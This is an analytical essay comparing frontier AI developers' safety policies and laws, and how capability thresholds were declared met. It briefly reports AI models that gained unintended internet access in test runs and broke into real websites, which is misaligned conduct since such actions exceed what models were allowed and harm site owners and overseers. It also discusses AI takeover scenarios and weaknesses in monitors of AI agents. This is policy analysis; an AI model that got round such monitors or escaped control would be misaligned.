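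Approval depends on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks, and the policy sets no maximum level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case that misaligned models pose little danger on eight claims, with headings such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Other headings describe outcomes as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An outsider can dispute any of these judgments but cannot tell from the policy how much worse the assessments would have to be before the executives stopped work.

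The executives lose the final say when a marginal risk argument plays a major part in the decision. Under this argument, AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high risk across the industry, but Anthropic's models add little to that risk because rivals' models are already dangerous. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good would come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

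This gives two other bodies a veto when a company would be tempted to excuse itself. But someone must first decide that industry-wide risk is high and that the argument plays a major part. A report that simply finds Anthropic's own safeguards adequate needs no extra approval, so executives under time pressure have a reason to prefer that conclusion. The 200 or more employees who receive the full report could object if they thought the reasoning was too convenient.

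Timing also weakens the checks. When Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. At OpenBrain's pace in September 2027, 30 days would bring more than four years of algorithmic progress. Where the policy calls for outside reviewers, they receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block anything.

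The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change to the policy, and the board must approve it. The board consults the trust but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect but does not have to give earlier notice, so it could in principle change a rule on the day it would have applied.

Critics and supporters of the policy agree that Anthropic made it flexible on purpose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The worked example in the previous section partly supports this, since a pause does little good if a rival immediately cancels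 it out. The argument is weaker when rivals would also slow down in response, and a policy that never promises to stop first gives them less reason to do so.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy lists the circumstances in which Anthropic must delay. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as long as it needs to, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

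A delay of this kind uses up the lead that justifies it. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a two-month lead too short to be significant. If its rivals continue at full speed, its promise to delay lasts about four months, whether or not the safety problem has been solved by then.

Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then at least match those competitors' overall risk reduction before continuing. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but does not have to delay.

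These promises don't cover the situation that takeover scenarios usually describe, in which a rival is close behind and at least one rival is careless. With a Chinese competitor two months behind, OpenBrain could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model, and it would struggle to get strong evidence that the competitor's model was safe. The same is true in the AI Futures Project's variant with two rivals a month behind. Under Appendix A, the company would be free to continue in either scenario.

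Anthropic writes that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover, and it had clarified in April 2026 that it can pause whenever it thinks fit. This permission doesn't help anyone forecast the committee's vote, because the company would be free to pause even without a policy.

Doubt was a reason to stop under the if-then commitments that Karnofsky described, whereas neither promise in Appendix A takes effect if Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It hopes that developers who make their safety work visible can avoid a race to the bottom. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, too, developers can keep to a safe pace only if they see quickly enough what the others are doing. Appendix A could therefore require much more than it does now if outside evaluators worked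 inside every leading company.

### How other companies divide the decisions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. Fully automated AI research is one of the Critical capabilities. The two signs of it are an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists and a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

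An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. So although OpenAI's halt is worded more firmly than anything in Anthropic's policy, much the same kind of person decides whether it applies. The sign that takes several months to confirm could also come too late, since OpenBrain's research is running at ten times its normal speed by June 2027 and the crisis over Agent-4 comes three months later.

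The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on approval before deployment. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a Google governance body decides whether the argument is good enough. For levels concerning AI research, this process can apply to large internal deployments as well as releases. Google describes some of the measures as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

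Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the company would stop developing a model at critical risk and would not release one at high risk. The trigger for stopping is narrow, because a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model or an existing tool could already do the same, the model does not meet the threshold, so Meta needs no separate exception for that case. That version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and had no threshold for a model escaping human control.

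xAI came closest to the numerical rule that one of Hubinger's readers had proposed. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, before deployment. An outsider with the score can say at once whether the model passed. But xAI chose the test and the passing mark, and a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

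The table compares these policies with the laws discussed below. Companies revise their policies often, so each row gives the date of the version it describes.

| Text | Who declares the threshold met | What must follow | Must work halt? | What excuses continuing | Who can amend it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned safeguards and published reports | Only with a clear lead, or when all close rivals are demonstrably safe | Losing the lead, or too little evidence about rivals | The board, with no notice period |
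| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chief executive or delegate, on internal advice | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with a review at least yearly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google, from its own tests | A response plan and a safety case | Deployment waits for internal approval | Some measures assume that the whole industry adopts them | Google, with a review at least yearly |
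| Meta, February 2025 | Meta's senior leaders | Safeguards, or no release | Yes, at critical risk | The same harm is possible without the model | Meta |
| xAI, August 2025 | xAI, from test scores | Safeguards that bring the scores within limits | Release waits | xAI sets the tests and limits | xAI |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | The developer, with the EU's AI Office able to check | Measures that make the risk acceptable | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | A finding that the risk is acceptable | The developer amends its framework and shows the AI Office within five working days |
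| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | Whatever its own framework requires | Only if its framework requires it | Amending the framework | The developer, which publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The developer | Much as in California | Only if its framework requires it | Amending the framework | The developer |

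### Does the EU forbid unacceptable risk?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in another way.

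People sometimes describe the Code as forbidding developers to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, and its wording supports this. Signatories commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must take measures to make them acceptable before continuing. It may have to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. Unlike the promises in Anthropic's appendix, this rule does not depend on what competitors do.

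The developer, however, decides which risks are acceptable. It writes a framework that divides risk into measurable levels, explains why some are acceptable, and applies those criteria with a safety margin. A developer with lenient criteria could follow the Code and continue with a model that a stricter developer would shelve.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, limits this freedom. It sees the unredacted framework and the developer's report on each model, and it can ask for more information or test a model itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to demand that it restrict or withdraw a model. Officials who do not gain if the company beats its competitors therefore give a second opinion, but usually after the developer has made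 its own decision. Whether they would overrule a company in the middle of a crisis again depends on the particular officials.

The Code also makes marginal risk arguments harder to use. Under its own policy, Anthropic could report that its models pose a significant absolute risk and continue because competitors are no safer. A signatory of the Code that found its risks unacceptable would have to stop, whatever its competitors did, so a signatory that wanted to continue would need to argue that its risks were acceptable. A strict rule that a developer applies to itself can therefore make its public statements less frank, as GovAI feared would happen if Anthropic kept a promise to pause alongside an escape clause.

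It is unclear how much of this would apply to Agent-4, because OpenBrain uses it only internally and the Act mainly governs models that a company places on the European market.

### The value of a duty to follow one's own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risk and decides on safeguards, including for models it uses only internally. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No official approves a framework or a model, and the law does not specify what a developer must do when a model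 reaches a given level of capability.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's approach. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

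A duty to comply with a framework is weaker than it looks if the developer can rewrite the framework. Breaching it may bring fines and damage the developer's reputation, while openly amending it brings losses of its own. A developer determined to continue will choose whichever option loses it less. In the previous section's example, the developer gained 5 by not pausing under ordinary pressure. If it would lose 2 by amending the framework, it would amend, and raising the fine for a breach from $1 million to $1 billion would not change its decision.

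Legislators who wanted such a duty to bind could make frameworks harder to amend instead. If a weaker framework took effect only after 90 days' notice, a developer that had reached its threshold would have to keep its old promise for those 90 days, which might be long enough for a board to calm down or a regulator to step in. California's law, by contrast, lets a developer make a material change first and publish it, with a justification, up to 30 days later.

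The duty is more useful against a developer that would rather hide a crossed threshold. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, and it protects employees who report dangers. Both provisions make hiding a breach riskier, though nobody knows whether the risk is high enough to deter it. If they do deter it, the developer may openly amend its framework instead, which at least lets rivals, reporters and legislators respond.

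The law also may not cover a company's best-known promises. GovAI notes that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If Anthropic broke Appendix A, California's attorney general would first have to show that the breach also violated the compliance framework, or that Anthropic had made misleading statements about it.

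Anthropic said in its June 2026 proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that it had supported state laws requiring disclosure but that transparency alone was no longer enough.

### Letting a government decide

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December, says that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the Accord encourages companies to let evaluators work inside them. None of these steps depends on a model reaching a threshold, so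 the Accord contains no pause trigger. It could still improve the information that pause triggers set elsewhere rely on.

In his November 30 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI development needs to slow down, but that stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. A waiting period would slow the use of new models in AI research, and an agency would govern the overall pace of development.

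The government could block a commercial release, or an internal training run or deployment, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wanted a defined administrative process so that these decisions would not be arbitrary or secret. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he suggested the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause was warranted. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) calls the combination close to "a license to train".

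Such a law would take three of the five decision points away from the company, since an agency would check the tests, declare the threshold met and judge the safeguards. Changing the rule would require Congress to act, which takes longer than a decision by a company's board. The agency's officials would still have to decide what risk is unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because so little is known about how to assess these risks. He still prefers giving the government the power to block a model over leaving the decision to companies that weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

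A government may also want its country's companies to win. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes to continue even though it includes government representatives.

Amodei's waiting period would leave less to judgment. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models, and an agency could make the period much longer. Under this rule, OpenBrain would have had two or three months to study Agent-4 before using its copies for research. Nobody would have had to prove that Agent-4 was dangerous. Officials would still need to decide which models were capable enough to be covered and what work counted as improving a successor, but they could settle much of this before a particular case arose.

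Lifland estimated how long the rule would delay AI progress, generously assuming that it started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. His median estimates were about two months for full automation of AI research and about 3.5 to 5 months for AI able to do nearly all white-collar work, with wide ranges around both. He considers these delays useful but far too short, because he expects the safety problem to take many years.

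The two also disagree about how to pace development beyond that. Amodei prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies spend on AI research. A modeler could predict the effect of a cap more easily, because an inspector can measure computing power, while somebody has to judge whether safeguards match a capability. But a cap slows careful and careless companies alike, and gives neither a reason to improve its safeguards.

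An earlier draft bill from Anthropic had a more specific trigger. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (October 2026) described a confidential copy that Politico had obtained. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reported that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. To apply the thresholds, officials would still have to estimate harm that had not yet happened, from a kind of model that nobody had used before.

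Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and courts to hold AI companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that obeying the new law should not protect a company from such claims. A court would judge the company's care only after the harm had occurred. The prospect of liability may make a board more careful, but after a takeover there might be no court to hear the claim.

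None of this is law. Eva Terry reported in the *National Review* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). After Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) to giving the head of the company winning the race so much say over how fast it goes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but as Parekh points out, a bill also needs the president's signature. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but Parekh notes that they named no government body to enforce them. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

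### Scores for texts and for conduct

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded the published frameworks of twelve companies. Their 65 criteria, based on risk management in other dangerous industries, covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from every other framework would have reached 52 percent. Almost none set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

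Those grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, and they measure how complete a text is. A framework could earn more points with a clearer threshold and still leave the chief executive free to ignore it. Sam Coggins and colleagues examined this freedom in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They analyzed what the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and concluded that it allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities.

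A policy's text is a poor guide to what a company will do. No rule in Anthropic's appendix required it to hold back a model in the autumn of 2026, yet Johnson reports that it delayed one by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. A company could also have a strict rule and never declare the threshold met. The text does show who has the authority to decide and what outsiders could call a breach. If a company continues past a threshold when its policy never required a halt, a forecaster should not count this as a broken promise.

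Compliance checks come closer to examining what a company does, but they tend to cover what is easy to verify. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not assess whether the company's decisions were right. A reviewer could confirm that the correct executives signed a report on time even if the report's reasoning was poor.

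In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke down the commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration into specific actions and looked for public evidence of each. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that had good security but did not publish the details would have scored the same as a company with no security.

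## Who decides that a trigger has been met: the record of threshold decisions

Between May 2025 and November 2026, several AI developers announced that a model had reached or might have reached a capability threshold. They usually did so without proof, which was more forthcoming than their incentive to stay silent would suggest. But in the cases below, the policies required safeguards and reports, and no developer had to stop training.

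### Biological weapons and the "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards that its policy called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had designed them for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. AI models called classifiers screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and block dangerous content. Tighter security protects the model's weights from theft.

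Some of the evidence came from a trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The improvement was large, but drafting a plan falls far short of acquiring a weapon, and Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Under its policy at the time, that was enough reason to apply the stricter safeguards, so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer did not have to decide how dangerous the model was.

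In February 2026 Anthropic used biological risk as its example of a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model can know a lot of biology without being able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

A test becomes weaker evidence of danger as more harmless models pass it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 30 percent, and every dangerous model passes the test. If only 5 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the developer's estimate to 90 percent. If 90 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises it only to 32 percent.

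Laboratory trials are more realistic, but they are slow. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. By the time the results came out, the models were more than six months old and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which has supported an extensive trial of this kind, also reported that stronger models are available before a study ends.

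When the evidence is this ambiguous, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. The evidence meets a rule that applies unless the developer can show a model is safe, but not one that applies only once somebody shows the model is dangerous. The people who wrote the rule may therefore have made the decision years earlier, which gives some support to the substitution view. But they made it only once, and a developer that treats doubt as sufficient will probably reach the same verdict on every later, stronger model, so the trigger won't help identify which of those models is dangerous.

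Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. This matters in a takeover scenario because a company can add safeguards on suspicion alone, while a rival two months behind has good reason to wait for proof.

Declaring the threshold met did not guarantee that the safeguards worked, either. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web) reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its past assessment of the risk after disclosing it. A modeler who recorded the safeguards as fully active from May 2025 would therefore be wrong about contractor conversations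 for eleven months.

### What OpenAI and Google decided

OpenAI followed much the same reasoning as Anthropic. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks, as having reached its High threshold for biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as having reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model could carry out a full attack on its own.

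Google relies more on early warnings. It sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so a model can set off the alert without Google having to declare that the model has reached that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google responded to the cyberattack alert by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

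This kind of alert gives a developer time to prepare, but it postpones the harder decision. When unsure whether a model had reached the threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI acted as if it had, while Google took the doubt as a reason to look more closely. All three companies released the models. Someone who knew only that developers would rather add safeguards than lose sales could have predicted most of these decisions.

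### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The threshold that matters most for takeover scenarios has produced more disagreement. Anthropic's policy treats it as met if either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

Anthropic's evidence had flaws even when the threshold still seemed far away. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR agreed with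 the conclusion, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was noticeably less sure of its low rating for this risk by August, because models were scoring near the top of its best task-based tests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes a newer test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent, so no model had met the threshold in that way. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 to itself but was not slowing development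 in general.

The pace of progress was much closer to the threshold. The public version of the August report, which covered events up to July 15, put the speed-up at less than twofold. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the acceleration in 2025, but it believed its models had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast.

The private version sounded less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the private version's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

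METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

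Anthropic's August answer was therefore defensible. The rule for research depends on whether Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, so a best guess slightly below two was enough for it to say no. Under the standard it used for biological weapons, which was met if it couldn't rule the danger out, it would have had to declare the threshold met in August. The difference came from the wording of the rules, since the state of knowledge was much the same in both cases.

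### How far apart the measurements are

METR published a wider study on the same day as its review. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR had spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The study's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

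| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report, to July 15 | Less than 2 |
| METR, from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR, main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Judgment of most of the METR team, October | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

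METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone cannot show whether the true figure is above or below two. The choice of comparison period could also make the later acceleration look larger than it was, because Anthropic went through a fairly slow stretch before late 2025.

METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as before but only 1.67 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), so the size of the speedup depends on which baseline is used.

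Anthropic's policy requires a doubling by this comparison as well as by the historical one. Read literally, the policy would require a pace of about 2.7 times the old rate, if the two causes are additive. People who accept all of METR's numbers can still disagree about whether the condition holds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the new pace only with the fastest sustained past rate and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted study.

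Cotra's essay also explains why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where this matters as much as labor, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Good ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers were working about ten times as fast. In an informal poll, employees put the figure at 12 for their own work, though METR treats this as very loose evidence.

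Anthropic describes the threshold as a potential early warning. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, its main fear is that AI progress will feed on itself until a single year brings an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times. A doubling is early compared with that, but on Cotra's estimate, work inside the company would already have changed beyond recognition by the time the warning came.

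### Four statements in sixteen days

Anthropic announced its decision in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. American companies must give investors this prospectus before a stock market listing. Zinner compared the relevant paragraph in three versions of the filing.

On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later, METR published its findings. On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

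The day before that last filing, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The card and the filing are compatible, since the card concerns one model while the filing also covers models that Anthropic has yet to build. But an outsider who read only the card would have misunderstood the company's position, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

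Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are responsible for this decision. Brinsa reports that the officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The prospectus may have helped bring the decision into the open. American law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company risks more by omitting something important there than in a voluntary safety report. In Lohmann's terms, Anthropic had gained an audience that could punish it. But investors want to know about anything that affects the value of their shares, and they may well welcome news of faster research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic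 will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. On that reading, the progress that met Anthropic's safety threshold was also progress on its business plan.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

A threshold that a company can meet by expecting acceleration, before observing it, is unusual, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on January 1, the company finishes a new model every two months, and it needs three models to tell a trend from a lucky jump. It will confirm the doubling at the end of June, after six months in which it made a year's worth of ordinary progress. A rule that allowed only observed acceleration would always take effect late, and the faster progress became, the more of it would happen before the rule took effect.

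Acting earlier, on a forecast, leaves outsiders less to check. METR could examine the acceleration that had already happened. A forecast depends on planned models, and METR listed forecasts of their performance among the things that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing. Zinner points out that the filing also omits which models the forecast covers, how large the expected speed-up is and when it is expected.

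The redactions went well beyond the forecasts. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, in its words, "much more than would be ideal". Evidence about unreleased models was particularly important. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there was one jump in capability and no lasting change of pace.

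This suggests that a scenario writer can't avoid guessing about leaders by forecasting when the trigger will be met. Even specialists underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. And once a company can treat a threshold as met because it expects to reach it, an outside forecaster has to predict the company's own forecast.

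### What followed from the determination

In August, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing all the measures it planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold. In October it finished one of them, the automated search for ways around its safeguards. Under the kind of if-then commitment Karnofsky described, any measure still missing in November would have been a reason to stop. But Anthropic had only stated its plans, so a missing measure is something for it to explain in its next report.

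Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the underlying data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. That left open whether it would have to delay development under Appendix A, which contains its promise to delay in cases where it has a clear lead or every close competitor is demonstrably safe. The appendix covers models Anthropic will soon have as well as those it already has, so the promise could apply after a determination based on future models.

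The other conditions are harder to meet. A company that warns investors about losing to its rivals can hardly claim clear evidence that none of them is close, and it would need to know a lot about their unreleased models to be sure they were all safe. Mowshowitz also understood the October filing to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators voluntarily but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The release of Mythos 5.2 went ahead in the same week as the determination.

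This case is a useful test for a scenario like *AI 2027* because the trigger was the right one and was met early enough. OpenBrain's algorithmic research reaches triple speed in January 2027, two months after Anthropic made its determination. Under the same policy, OpenBrain would have told investors about the milestone, improved its logging and security, and gone on to build Agent-4. The logs might have helped the safety team catch Agent-4 sooner, but the committee would still have been free to vote either way.

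### Raising a risk rating without a threshold

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, the other threat that matters for a takeover, from "very low" to "low" after a series of cybersecurity incidents. The company wrote that its arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but it chose the more cautious rating because it had become less certain.

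Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium", and notes that nobody seems to have a strict definition of any of these words. A rating based on judgment can reflect surprises that no one wrote a test for, as this one did, but forecasters have little basis for predicting it.

Any trigger for misalignment depends on somebody noticing the misbehavior. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that in three incidents they broke into real websites. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic has automated monitors for its internal AI agents, and its researchers read about 50 of the most worrying transcripts a week. A METR employee who tested the monitoring system found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. In *AI 2027*, the safety team has its evidence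 before the crisis begins, whereas a real company might have the same evidence in its logs without knowing it.

### What the declarations are worth as evidence

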